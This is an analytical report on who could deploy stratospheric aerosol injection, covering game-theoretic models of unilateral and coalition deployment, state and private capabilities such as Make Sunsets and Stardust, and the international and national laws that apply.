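All five countries want some cooling, but their total loss is higher under the free driver than with no cooling. The last 0.7°C of cooling is the most harmful overall, since it reduces the fifth country's loss by 0.49 but increases the others' combined losses by 3.78. The total loss is lowest, at 1.03, with 0.68°C of cooling, which is the average of what the five countries want.

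The result depends on the numbers. If the fifth country wanted only 1°C of cooling, the group would be better off with its programme than with none. If cooling were expensive, the free driver would stop somewhat short of its ideal. But as long as one country can add cooling and nobody can take it away, that country can impose more than the others want.

### Weitzman's vote

Weitzman proposed that countries vote on the level of cooling and that any increase should need a three-quarters majority. He used a different measure of loss from the squares above. He assumed that too much cooling is riskier than too little, and gave each excess degree three times the weight of each missing degree:

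*loss from too much cooling = ¾ × excess*

*loss from too little cooling = ¼ × shortfall*

Suppose a small increase in cooling hurts each person who already has enough three times as much as it helps each person who wants more. The increase is worthwhile only if at least three people want it for every one who does not, which is a three-quarters majority. Weitzman proved that under these assumptions, a vote with this threshold settles on the level of cooling with the lowest total loss. If the harm were four times the benefit, the right majority would be four-fifths.

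In the five-country example, four countries vote to go from 0.2 to 0.4°C, and the increase passes with 80% of the votes. Only three want to go to 0.5°C, so that proposal fails with 60%. A reduction needs a quarter of the votes, but only one of the five countries (20%) wants less than 0.4°C. The level therefore stays at 0.4°C.

The vote also gives countries no reason to exaggerate. The fifth country already votes for every increase up to 1.5°C, and claiming to want 5°C would not change the result. If the countries averaged their demands instead, that country could get its 1.5°C by asking for 5.6°C.

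Weitzman called his own proposal almost surely naive. It assumes that everyone weighs excess and shortfall in the same way, and that countries would obey the result. He had no good answer to why a country able to act alone would give up that power. He did point out one advantage over emissions negotiations, since countries would not first have to agree on who pays.

The low voting threshold for reductions could be dangerous. Weitzman suggested giving countries votes in proportion to their populations. China and India have about a third of the world's people, so together they could vote to end a large programme at once. The model has no timescale and treats a sudden cut as harmless, but it could cause a termination shock. A workable version would have to limit how fast the cooling could fall.

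### The most optimistic actor

An actor may deploy alone for unselfish reasons. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet and that all want what is best for the world. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but the twentieth decides that the benefits outweigh them, goes ahead, and lowers the global temperature by almost 1°C.

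The countries in this example disagree about the facts, whereas Weitzman's countries want different things. Each country's estimate of the benefits contains some error, so even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably too high, and the country that made it is the one that acts. Auctions have the same problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

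If deployment would in fact be harmful, and each of N actors has an independent chance p of wrongly judging it good, then:

*chance that someone acts = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

With ten actors and a 5% chance each, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

| Number of actors | Chance of deployment if any one can act | Chance if at least two must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | None |
| 5 | 23% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% |
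| 20 | 64% | 26% |

In a group of ten, requiring one other actor to agree removes most of the risk. Requiring a majority to agree would reduce it to less than one in 300,000.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. If they can't communicate, each can demand a larger expected benefit, because its estimate affects the outcome only if it is the most optimistic. In one version of their model, an actor in a group of four should go ahead only if its estimate of the benefit is at least as large as a typical error. Or the actors can keep their own opinions but defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote. An actor that can't hold a vote can go ahead only if it expects that a majority would approve.

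Any vote on whether to deploy stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would first require agreement on who can vote. Limiting the vote to countries able to deploy SAI would exclude most of the people affected. It could also bias the result toward deployment, because a country that thought SAI was a bad idea may never have developed the aircraft for it.

The 40% figure assumes that governments' errors are independent. But governments would read the same studies and use similar climate models, and they might consult the same AI model. If their errors always coincided, the chance that any of them acted would fall from 40% to 5%. But voting would then give no protection, because in that 5% of cases they would all vote for the harmful programme.

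The model also treats deployment as a single decision, whereas SAI would begin slowly. During the first years, other governments could object, and the country responsible could stop without causing a shock. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse is milder when people can undo an action, and add that the opposite problem arises when any one actor can block a plan. If ten countries all had to approve a good programme, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would block it.

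History does not clearly favour their advice. They admit that many people who acted against the majority view seem to have done good, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to defend acting alone. But leaks and scientific heresies are a weak guide to SAI, which could change rainfall in every country.

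### The case that nobody would act alone

Horton (2011), in *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism*, called the fear of unilateral deployment "largely misplaced". His main reason, given in an online discussion, was that the result of one country's programme depends on what other countries do. They might cut or increase their emissions, start their own programmes, or take countermeasures. A government that wanted a particular climate would therefore need their cooperation, and Horton expected this to push countries towards negotiation.

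His argument is strongest for a country that wants a predictable climate for decades. It is weaker for one that only wants a lower global temperature soon, because other countries' emissions change that temperature slowly. A government facing a deadly heatwave might also start first and negotiate later, though it would still risk sanctions or attacks on its aircraft. He, Smith and Keith later argued that only the United States and China could override such opposition. If so, few countries could act as free drivers.

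A coalition of countries might also deploy against the wishes of those outside it. In *Strategic Incentives for Climate Geoengineering to Exclude Broad Participation*, Ricke, Moreno-Cruz and Caldeira (2013) used climate-model results to study which coalitions would form. They found an incentive to keep the coalition as small as possible while still powerful enough to deploy, because each new member's preferences move the temperature away from what the existing members want.

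The five-country example shows why. Suppose the countries that want 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8°C of cooling can together deploy and prevent anyone else from changing the result. If they choose the average of their preferences, they cool the planet by 0.57°C and their combined loss is 0.09. Admitting the country that wants 1.5°C would raise the cooling to 0.8°C and their combined loss to 0.25. Admitting the country that wants 0.2°C instead would raise their loss to 0.11, so the three would do best to refuse both.

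Some countries might ask to join a coalition deploying SAI and be turned away, whereas the usual difficulty in climate negotiations is persuading reluctant countries to join.

### Cancelling someone else's cooling

Weitzman's result depends on his assumption that countries can't easily undo each other's cooling. Canceling or reversing another state's cooling is called counter-geoengineering. In *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*, Parker, Horton and Keith (2018) considered two ways to do it: releasing something that warms the planet, or making the reflective particles disappear sooner. Nobody has developed either into a working system.

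If countries had a system to cancel each other's cooling, it might deter them from deploying alone, because they would gain little by it. It might also lead to what Barrett called "geoengineering wars". In *Strategic Implications of Counter-Geoengineering*, Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019) modelled countries with this ability and found that it prevents the free-driver outcome, in which the country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everyone. Instead, countries may agree on a level of cooling, agree to do nothing, or fight over the temperature with opposing programmes, depending mainly on how far apart their preferred temperatures are.

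An invented example with two countries shows how damaging a fight could be. Country A wants 1.5°C of cooling and country B wants 0.5°C. Each country's loss is the square of its gap, as before, plus a small penalty of 0.1 times the square of the cooling or warming it produces. In the fight, each country minimizes its own loss given what the other is doing.

| Outcome | Cooling by A | Warming by B | Net cooling | A's loss | B's loss |
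|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| B cannot respond | 1.36°C | 0 | 1.36°C | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| They fight | 5.48°C | 4.52°C | 0.95°C | 3.30 | 2.25 |
| They agree | 0.95°C | 0 | 0.95°C | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The fight and the agreement produce the same temperature, but the fight leaves both countries worse off than if neither had acted. The threat of a fight makes the agreement possible, because A would have no reason to accept 0.95°C if B could not respond.

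These numbers leave out the physical side effects. Opposing programmes might cancel each other's effect on temperature but not on rainfall. If B's warming acted like carbon dioxide, the rough figures given earlier for SAI and carbon dioxide imply that global rainfall would fall by about 7% in the fight and 2.4% under the agreement. If A's programme then broke down while B's warming continued, the planet could warm by several degrees.

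Automatic control could start such a fight without anyone intending it. Suppose A and B each use a feedback controller like the one Kravitz and colleagues tested, with different target temperatures. If both can only cool the planet, the controller with the warmer target cuts its dose to zero and the one with the cooler target sets the level of cooling, as Weitzman's model predicts. If B can also warm the planet, neither controller reaches its target. Each responds to the sum of its past errors, which grows every year, so both keep increasing their doses until they run out of aircraft or material, or someone intervenes.

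### Cooling as an instrument of power

All these models assume that countries care about the temperature. *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* (Möller and Young, 2026) argues that researchers should drop that assumption. Simulations of well-run programmes often assume that countries will cooperate for a century or more, but nuclear arms control agreements have collapsed and great-power rivalry has grown. A state might use SAI to gain an advantage or show its strength. The paper cites a British security think tank's suggestion that Russia could deploy it to cause disruption.

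Many climate scientists argue that SAI would make a poor weapon because nobody can aim it at one country and it would also affect the state using it. Möller and Young answer that states have built nuclear and biological weapons despite similar problems. A state can also coerce others without deploying a technology, by threatening to use it or withhold it. Once other countries depended on one state's cooling, a threat to stop would carry the risk of termination shock.

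Suspicion alone could cause conflict. Olaf Corry, who studies security at the University of Leeds, warns in The Ecologist's *Weaponising solar geoengineering* that people could blame SAI for droughts, floods or storms. Natural variation would make such claims hard to disprove.

Möller and Young want climate scientists to work with political scientists on worst-case scenarios, including some where the deploying state has no interest in the climate. Governments could then prepare safeguards, such as a hotline like the one between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. They acknowledge that emulators that can test thousands of erratic programmes could also help a hostile state design one.

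Their essay argues that states are as likely to use SAI for other strategic purposes as for the climate, but offers no data to support equal odds. Their case that researchers have neglected hostile uses is stronger than their case that such uses are probable.

### Telling the theories apart

The theories overlap, but each makes at least one prediction that the others do not.

| Theory | Who deploys | Distinctive prediction |
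|---|---|---|
| Free driver | The capable country that wants the most cooling | Other countries stop their own flights once it starts |
| Unilateralist's curse | The most optimistic actor | Sharing evidence makes deployment less likely, even if nobody's interests change |
| Horton's multilateral pressure | A broad group, or nobody | Capable countries negotiate before they deploy |
| Exclusive coalition | The smallest group with enough power | Members turn away countries that want to join |
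| Counter-geoengineering | Depends on how far preferences differ | The ability to warm the planet changes how much others cool it |
| Strategic competition | A state seeking power over others | Programmes grow in response to rivals' programmes rather than to heat |

Nobody has yet built a suitable fleet, so the absence of deployment does not favour one theory over another. What governments do before deployment might. If a government increased its spending on SAI after a rival's announcement rather than after a run of hot summers, that would support Möller and Young. Ricke and colleagues would be supported if a few countries began planning together and refused to let others help choose the target temperature.

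## Which states, companies and individuals could deploy

The number of actors that could deploy stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) depends mainly on how much cooling they want and how fast. Almost any government, and many companies and rich individuals, could put a few tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. But cooling the planet by one degree would take hundreds of aircraft that nobody has built, and enough power to keep them flying while other countries tried to stop them.

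### One degree by 2050

Horton and colleagues worked out who could run one very demanding programme, which they call a PLUS deployment (planetary, large-scale, uninterrupted and speedy). Flights over the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres would make the planet 1°C cooler by 2050 than it would be without SAI. This would cool the planet by about 0.5°C per decade, more than twice as fast as it is now warming. The researchers do not think this would be sensible, but they chose it because some influential commentators have proposed something similar.

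To deploy solar geoengineering alone, a country must be able to deliver the particles continuously, at the right height and latitudes. It must also be powerful enough to carry on when other countries strongly object.

The first test depends mostly on aircraft. Horton and colleagues assume that the programme would release 1 to 10 million tonnes of sulphur a year, which would take from just under a hundred to several hundred planes. By Reflective's figures, one degree of cooling needs roughly 3 to 7 million tonnes of sulphur, so the smallest of these fleets would be too small for that. Only a few established companies could design the planes and the engines, which must burn steadily in very thin air. The ten technically capable states are the home countries of those companies.

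| State | Leading airframe makers | Leading engine makers | Airbases in the tropics or subtropics |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Boeing, Lockheed, Gulfstream, Northrop | General Electric, Pratt & Whitney | Yes |
| China | COMAC | Aviation Industry Corporation of China | Yes, through projects abroad |
| France | Airbus, Dassault | Safran | Yes |
| Russia | United Aircraft Corporation | United Engine Corporation | Yes, but not secure |
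| Germany | Airbus | MTU | No |
| United Kingdom | None named | Rolls-Royce | Yes |
| Brazil | Embraer | None named | Yes |
| India | Hindustan Aeronautics | None named | Possibly, as it is near the equator |
| Canada | Bombardier | None named | No |
| Japan | None named | Ishikawajima-Harima | No |

The list is generous, since five of the ten have a leading maker of airframes or of engines but not both, and would have to buy the other abroad. Horton and colleagues accept that no country is fully self-sufficient, but a supplier's government could refuse the sale. Russia's access to airbases depends on what happens to its base in Syria and to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, in Africa. On a strict reading, only the United States, China and France clearly pass the first test today.

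Horton and colleagues argue that private actors could not deploy solar geoengineering from aircraft without a government's help. Aerospace companies rely on their home governments for orders, money and political support, so they would be very unlikely to build the aircraft if those governments objected. A billionaire who owned such a company would have the same problem. The analysis might not apply if an unforeseen invention let other firms build the planes.

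### Carrying on over objections

The second test leaves only the United States and China. Horton and colleagues argue that the world is bipolar, meaning that two states are far stronger than all the others. Adjusted for differences in prices, China's economy was worth about $33 trillion in 2023 and America's about $27 trillion, while India came third with about $13 trillion. The gap between these two states and the rest is less clear in military spending. China spends about a third as much as the United States and Russia about an eighth, which puts China closer to Russia than to the United States.

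If India began a programme that the United States and China both opposed, China could cut off the ingredients that India's drug makers import. It could also press Russia, which depends increasingly on Chinese support, to withhold spare parts for India's armed forces. Either superpower could attack India's digital infrastructure. Horton and colleagues conclude that such pressure would almost certainly stop India or any other lesser power.

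Economists who study the same situation are less sure. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a paper on how SAI might affect asset prices, treats deployment by a single country as feasible because the method is cheap and easy to carry out. It argues that sanctions might not deter a government facing millions of deaths from heat or floods. Other countries might agree to deploy together first, to avoid leaving the decision to the most desperate one.

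The two papers disagree partly because *The Geoengineering Put* is about whether a government would be willing to act, while Horton and colleagues ask whether it could succeed. Their examples for India are economic and digital pressure, which a desperate government might endure for some time. To be certain of ending the flights, the superpowers might have to attack a nuclear-armed country's airbases, and it is unclear whether they would do that over a few tenths of a degree.

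A programme would probably go ahead if the United States and China both supported it, and probably would not if both opposed it. If they disagreed, Horton and colleagues think nobody could predict the result. They worry that new airbases or engine programmes could worsen existing disputes over trade and security, and in the worst case help start a war. Neither government had an official position on SAI when Horton and colleagues wrote.

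### Three Cold War disputes

Horton and colleagues checked their reasoning against three occasions when the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with an activity that might harm a shared part of the planet or space.

In 1959, twelve countries, seven of which claimed territory in Antarctica, met to decide the future of research there. Chile had earlier suggested freezing all the claims, but it now resisted the idea, as did Argentina and Australia. All three gave in after the Soviet Union tacitly accepted the freeze and the United States publicly pressed them to agree, and the research continued.

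The second case is nuclear testing. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. France and China refused to join, but France moved its tests underground in 1974 and China in 1980, after years of protest and some American technical help.

The third is Project West Ford, an American military plan to put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. Astronomers feared the needles would interfere with their observations. A first launch failed in 1961, and the Soviet Union then threatened to destroy any second experiment by sending needles round the Earth in the opposite direction. The United States launched again in May 1963. The experiment worked, and the Soviet Union sent a letter of complaint to the United Nations.

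Horton and colleagues read the cases as support for their theory because the activity went ahead when the superpowers agreed on it, stopped when they opposed it, and remained unsettled when they disagreed. The cases can offer only modest support because there are just three and Horton and colleagues chose them. Two also contain evidence against the theory.

France kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere for 11 years after the 1963 ban and China for 17, although both superpowers wanted them to stop. Pressure that took this long to work might come too late for solar geoengineering. Within 15 years, Smith and Wagner's proposed fleet would be masking enough warming to make a sudden halt dangerous, whereas stopping nuclear tests carried no such risk. The United States went ahead with West Ford despite the Soviet threat, and a superpower that wanted to deploy might also go ahead despite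 threats.

### How much depends on the scenario

The scenario assumes sulphur, because scientists know from volcanic eruptions that it cools the planet. Journalist James Temple writes that researchers have yet to settle which substance an aircraft should carry, because questions remain about safety, cost and effectiveness. But switching to solid particles would probably not let more countries take part. *Engineering and logistical concerns add practical limitations to stratospheric aerosol injection strategies* concludes that there may be fewer low-risk ways to carry out SAI than the literature suggests, particularly with solids. A manufactured particle might also come from a single company, whereas sulphur is cheap and available almost everywhere.

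The assumption of two superpowers may not hold until 2050. India could catch up, and Horton and colleagues acknowledge that others expect it to. Other capable states would also have more freedom if the United States and China cared little about SAI.

Suitable aircraft may become easier to build than previously assumed. SRM360's *Planes for SAI May Be Closer and Cheaper Than Previously Thought* describes the IR-1, an uncrewed plane designed by a small American company, Iris Aero. The company says it could build two prototypes in three years for about $120 million. With a larger partner, another $1 billion and three more years, the design would be ready for mass production. Each plane would carry nearly 7 tonnes to an altitude of about 18 km, twice a day. A fleet of 267 would deliver roughly a million tonnes of material a year, which would cool the planet by about 0.1°C if the material were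 sulphur dioxide.

Developing and buying that fleet would cost about $6.5 billion, and flying it would cost another $930 million a year, not including airbases or sulphur. Many billionaires could afford this. These are a company's figures for its own product, but Wake Smith, who designed an earlier aircraft for SAI, agreed that the plane needs no technological breakthrough.

The engine would still limit who could use the IR-1. The plane relies on an existing Rolls-Royce model, and SRM360 quotes Joshua Horton as saying that the company is closely tied to the US and British defence industries. Horton accepts that building a fleet might take five years instead of ten, but says a large programme would also need new infrastructure. A cheaper plane therefore increases the number of people who could pay for SAI more than the number who could carry it out without a government's permission.

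### Starting small

Harvard's climate institute reported in November 2026 that rogue actors were unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature (Salata Institute, *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?*, 2026). This agrees with Horton and colleagues, though Horton also works at Harvard, so the two findings may not be fully independent. Horton and colleagues consider money the smaller obstacle, and they think the largest companies and the richest individuals might be able to afford even a large programme.

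A rogue actor who only wants to start deployment is harder to rule out. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, which Horton wrote with Pete Irvine, considers someone who releases 5 tonnes of sulphur dioxide from a modified business jet to force the subject onto the international agenda. A small country, a company or an individual could do this today for around $30 million, but it would have no meaningful effect on the climate.

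An Arctic programme could use modified airliners. Horton and Irvine estimate that it would take at least ten years to prepare, and that about 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year would then cool the planet by 0.1°C.

| Programme | Global cooling | Aircraft | Cost | Main limit on who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off stunt | None that matters | One modified business jet | About $30 million | Almost none |
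| Arctic programme | 0.1°C | Modified airliners | Billions of dollars a year | Airports in the far north |
| IR-1 fleet | About 0.1°C | 267 new uncrewed planes | $6.5 billion, then $0.9 billion a year for flying | Access to the engine |
| Planetary programme | 1°C | Hundreds of new planes | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Power to resist other states |

Even a polar programme would be hard for one country to run alone. In Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024), Smith describes one that covers both poles. Northern flights might leave from airports such as Stockholm, St Petersburg and Anchorage, which would each have to double in size. Southern flights would need a new airport in Chile and another in Argentina. He puts the additional cost at about $15 billion and thinks only the largest economies could pay it. The sites he names are in five countries,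 and any of those governments could refuse to host the flights.

Horton and colleagues treat a small initial programme as the main gap in their own argument. Any of the ten technically capable states could begin one large enough to change the haze worldwide but small enough that the state could claim it harmed nobody abroad. The superpowers might not object strongly. Once flights had begun, governments might change their views, which could make a larger programme easier or harder to start.

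Nobody could keep a programme of any importance secret, however. In *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs*, Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026) examine two ways outsiders could spot one: satellites that already track sulphur pollution could detect the plumes soon after release, and observers could see the fleet. A small experiment could easily escape notice, but Smith and colleagues conclude that others would discover a programme long before it affected their climate. They would then have time to object, as long as someone was monitoring for such programmes.

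### Many small balloons

*Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* (Reynolds and Wagner, 2019) examines a scenario in which environmental groups and individuals around the world each release small high-altitude balloons. These would be harder to see than a large fleet, and harder to blame on a single owner. Reynolds and Wagner judge the scenario technically possible, economically feasible and potentially disruptive to international politics. A government could tolerate the releases, or secretly pay for them, without admitting responsibility. MIT Technology Review's *Climate activists with cheap balloons could create a DIY geoengineering nightmare* quotes their warning that such activity would be "difficult to eradicate altogether".

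The method avoids several obstacles Horton describes, since it needs no special aircraft, large airbases or aerospace companies. It might also evade the detection methods that Smith and colleagues examined, because there would be no fleet to spot, and thousands of scattered releases would produce much weaker plumes than a few large ones. Satellites could still measure the haze if it grew thick enough, but it would be hard to identify who had caused it.

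Balloons would be a very inefficient way to cool the planet. Cooling it by about 0.1°C would take a million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. If each balloon carried 5 kg, that would require 200 million balloons a year, or nearly 550,000 a day. At Smith and Wagner's estimate of $40,000 a tonne for balloons, the total would be $40 billion a year. A million volunteers would each have to spend $40,000 and launch 200 balloons every year.

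States would probably notice a movement of that size and try to stop it. A few thousand balloons could still cause trouble, because a government that blamed a drought on its neighbour might treat them as proof, even if they had no measurable effect on the weather.

### Make Sunsets and its credits

One company, Make Sunsets, already works in roughly this way. Its founder, Luke Iseman, released his first balloons in Mexico in 2022, and the firm pays for its launches by selling "cooling credits". *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, an update by Chalmin (2026) for the campaign group Geoengineering Monitor, also describes a patent that the firm offers royalty-free, so anyone could copy its method.

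The firm says that one gram of sulphur dioxide offsets the warming from one tonne of carbon dioxide for a year, which seems too optimistic. If that were true, a million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year would offset 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 0.45°C of warming by the IPCC's best estimate. Reflective estimates that the same amount would cool the planet by 0.07 to 0.17°C. On those figures, a gram offsets only about 160 to 380 kg of carbon dioxide, provided the balloon bursts high enough for the haze to last. The buyer would also have to renew the credit every year for centuries.

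Make Sunsets, a tiny company, has released sulphur dioxide and attracted worldwide attention, but it has not shown that a company its size could cool anything. Horton and Irvine say in SRM360's article that its method cannot feasibly be scaled up.

### Stardust

Stardust Solutions has far more money and instead plans to develop a complete system for governments to use. According to Geoengineering Monitor, the company is incorporated in Delaware, has its headquarters outside Tel Aviv and has tested equipment outdoors since 2024. In October 2025 it raised $60 million in venture capital. It planned to begin releasing its own reflective particles in 2026 from aircraft at about 18 km, but by February it had not publicly said where.

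For most of that time, Stardust kept the composition of its particle secret while it sought a patent, so outside scientists could not check whether the particle was safe. It disclosed the composition in May 2026, and some of its research is also becoming public. Three employees helped write *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026), a laboratory study of how candidate minerals take up gases found in the stratosphere. Such reactions could affect the ozone layer. The paper declares their connection to the company, but independent laboratories would still need to repeat the measurements.

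Stardust wrote its own safety rules. They may restrain its engineers, but the company can change them without outside approval. Its plans have already changed once. It showed investors a timetable that led to deployment by 2035, but now says the timetable no longer reflects its thinking.

Stardust says governments must decide whether to use the technology. Critics reply that its investors will make money only if a government decides to use it, which gives the company a reason to argue for deployment and play down bad results. The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2026), a German foundation that opposes solar geoengineering, makes a broader form of this argument in its preface to a paper by Kevin Surprise and JP Sapinski. The preface attributes solar geoengineering's move into mainstream climate politics largely to a sharp rise in funding for advocacy as well as research.

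Stardust's position is partly believable because, if Horton is right about aircraft and airbases, the company could not cool the planet without a government. But it could influence the decision long before any vote by supplying the evidence, the equipment and the estimates of risk. A government that came to rely on a patented particle would also be at risk if the supplier failed or raised its price, though it could reduce that risk by keeping sulphur as a substitute.

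Lazard finds that states and private firms increasingly see geoengineering research as a way to gain a strategic edge. A state might therefore support a domestic geoengineering company mainly to avoid depending on a foreign one, even if it did not intend to deploy.

### Musk's satellites

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, wrote on X in November 2025 that a large constellation of solar-powered AI satellites could prevent global warming by slightly adjusting how much sunlight reaches the Earth. Qazinform's *Scientists explore giant sunshade to cool Earth* (2026) reproduces a post from 30 August 2026 in which he returned to the idea. He described "sentient satellites" at Lagrange points, where the gravity of the Sun and the Earth lets an object keep pace with the Earth. Mass drivers, a kind of electromagnetic catapult, would launch them from the Moon.

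Neither post set out a design, but the Planetary Sunshade Institute, a non-profit, has studied what a sunshade would involve. According to Qazinform, the institute estimates that blocking about 1% of sunlight would cool the planet by roughly 1°C. One option is a group of around 5,000 rotating satellites, each about 40 km across, some 2 million km from Earth. They would need nearly 70 million tonnes of material, about 1,500 times what people have launched into space so far.

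The shade must be so large because the Sun's disc, seen from the Earth, covers a circle about 18,600 km wide at a distance of 2 million km. To hide 1% of that circle, the satellites would have to block about 2.7 million square kilometres, almost the size of Argentina. If rockets carried 100 tonnes at a time, launching 70 million tonnes from the Earth would take 700,000 flights, or 96 a day for twenty years. Musk's plan avoids most of those flights by using the Moon, but someone would first have to build mines, factories and launchers there.

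The institute thinks construction could begin in 20 to 40 years, depending on progress with heavy rockets. It says there is too little information to estimate the cost reliably. Chantal Cappelletti, an engineer at the University of Nottingham, suggests tens of trillions of dollars. Even $10 trillion would pay for more than 500 years of SAI to provide one degree of cooling, at Smith's estimate of $18 billion a year per degree. A cloud of dust between the Earth and the Sun might need hundreds of times less material than the satellites, but researchers consider it more speculative.

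The AI is the easiest part of the proposal. In climate models, a rule simple enough for a spreadsheet already sets how much sunlight to block, and software could turn the satellites to match. If anyone built such a shade, its operator could change the amount of sunlight much faster than with SAI, because tilting a satellite takes effect almost immediately, while haze takes a year or more to clear. An error or an attack could take effect just as quickly.

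## Which laws apply, and what they leave out

No treaty forbids a peaceful programme of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), and none gives governments a way to get permission for one. In a brief, the United Nations Scientific Advisory Board found no international legal framework specific to large-scale deployment (United Nations, 2025). The closest agreements deal with warfare, wildlife, dumping at sea or the ozone layer, and cover SAI only where it overlaps with those subjects.

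A treaty binds only the states that join it. The positions of the United States and China matter most because, in Horton and colleagues' analysis, no other country could keep a large programme going over strong objections.

| Rule | Binds the United States? | Binds China? | Would it stop a peaceful SAI programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENMOD convention (1977) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Biodiversity decision (2010) | No | Only as guidance | No, but it gives opponents an argument |
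| London Protocol amendment (2013) | No | No | No |
| Ozone treaties (1985 and 1987) | Yes | Yes | Not as they stand |
| Duty not to harm other states | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if the harm was foreseeable |

### Treaties and custom

ENMOD, the convention on hostile uses of environmental modification, was drawn up after the United States seeded clouds during the Vietnam War to try to lengthen the monsoon over enemy supply routes. Its parties promise not to use such techniques as a weapon against one another if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. SAI would have effects on that scale, but the convention expressly does not restrict peaceful uses. A government that cooled the planet to protect its own farmers would not break it, even if a neighbour lost its rain. ENMOD would apply if a state used SAI to hurt a rival, and the victim could then complain to the UN Security Council,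 where the United States, China and Russia can each veto any action. France, one of the ten states Horton and colleagues consider technically capable of SAI, never joined the convention.

In 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to ensure that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it. They exempted small studies in a controlled setting. Campaigners often call this decision a de facto moratorium, but the text only "invites" governments to consider it as guidance, and the United States never ratified the convention.

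The London Protocol, a 1996 treaty on dumping waste at sea, could provide binding rules for some methods. In 2013 its parties adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering, but it is still not in force. An amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of the parties accept it, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol*, a record of an earlier change. The Protocol has more than fifty parties, so at least 34 would have to accept. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* listed nine acceptances in August 2026, from Britain's in 2016 to Croatia's in 2025. At about one acceptance a year, the amendment would take effect around 2050.

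Even then, the amendment would probably not cover SAI. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) quotes it as covering "the placement of matter into the sea" from ships, aircraft and platforms. SAI places matter in the air, and much of it comes down on land. The amendment also restricts only the activities it lists, and ocean fertilisation is the only one listed. IMO's *Marine geoengineering*, a web page from the UN shipping agency that hosts the treaty, wrongly describes this as a list of permitted methods.

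Marine cloud brightening has a better chance of joining the list, because the agency counts it as marine geoengineering. In 2025 the parties were drafting a way to assess research on brightening the ocean and the clouds above it, according to IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*. But at their October 2026 meeting they adopted frameworks for only three techniques, as PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026) reports, and all three remove carbon dioxide.

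Every UN member has joined the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 requires countries to control activities likely to cause harm by changing the ozone layer. Since SAI could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, opponents could argue that this duty applies. But the specific limits, set out in the Montreal Protocol, cover only listed chemicals, and sulphur dioxide is not on the list. The parties could add it, but the change would bind only countries that ratified it. A programme could also switch to particles that do less damage to ozone. Stardust, for example, now proposes a form of silica that it says barely reacts with the relevant gases.

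Customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, includes a duty to prevent significant environmental harm to other countries. A government must take reasonable care, which usually means assessing a risky project, warning the countries it might affect and consulting them. The duty also covers private projects, because a state must regulate the companies under its control.

International courts have recently strengthened this duty in three advisory opinions, cited in *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026), a statement from the academic campaign Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked states' duty of care toward the oceans to the precautionary approach, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse ignoring a serious risk. The International Court of Justice confirmed in July 2025 that the duty to prevent harm binds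 all states. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further and reversed the burden of proof in environmental cases. The campaign concludes that anyone who wants to deploy SAI must first show that it is safe and governable, which the campaign thinks nobody can do.

None of the three opinions decided a case about SAI. A government accused of breaking the duty could reply that warming would have done more harm. The campaign rejects this kind of comparison because it weighs one speculative risk against another, but a court might accept it. An injured country might also struggle to have its case heard, because the International Court of Justice can judge a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it for disputes in general.

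### Two resolutions that failed

Switzerland has twice asked the UN Environment Assembly, where the world's governments discuss environmental policy, to examine geoengineering. In 2019 it proposed an assessment of the science and possible governance. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed the plan, according to *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN*, and it failed. In 2024 Switzerland proposed only an expert group on solar radiation modification.

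Far more countries took part in the second debate. Several African and Latin American governments had different fears from those of the United States, and the African states wanted the text to recognise their environment ministers' call for a global agreement not to use the technology. The Assembly did not adopt this proposal either. Neither proposal would have restricted deployment, and governments have yet to agree even on who should study the question.

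### National laws

Under a 1971 statute, anyone who modifies the weather in the United States must report it to the federal government but does not need permission. The regulations cover releasing gases or particles to change how much sunlight reaches the Earth. The maximum fine for breaking the law is $10,000, less than the cost of delivering one tonne of sulphur dioxide with any existing method Smith and Wagner examined.

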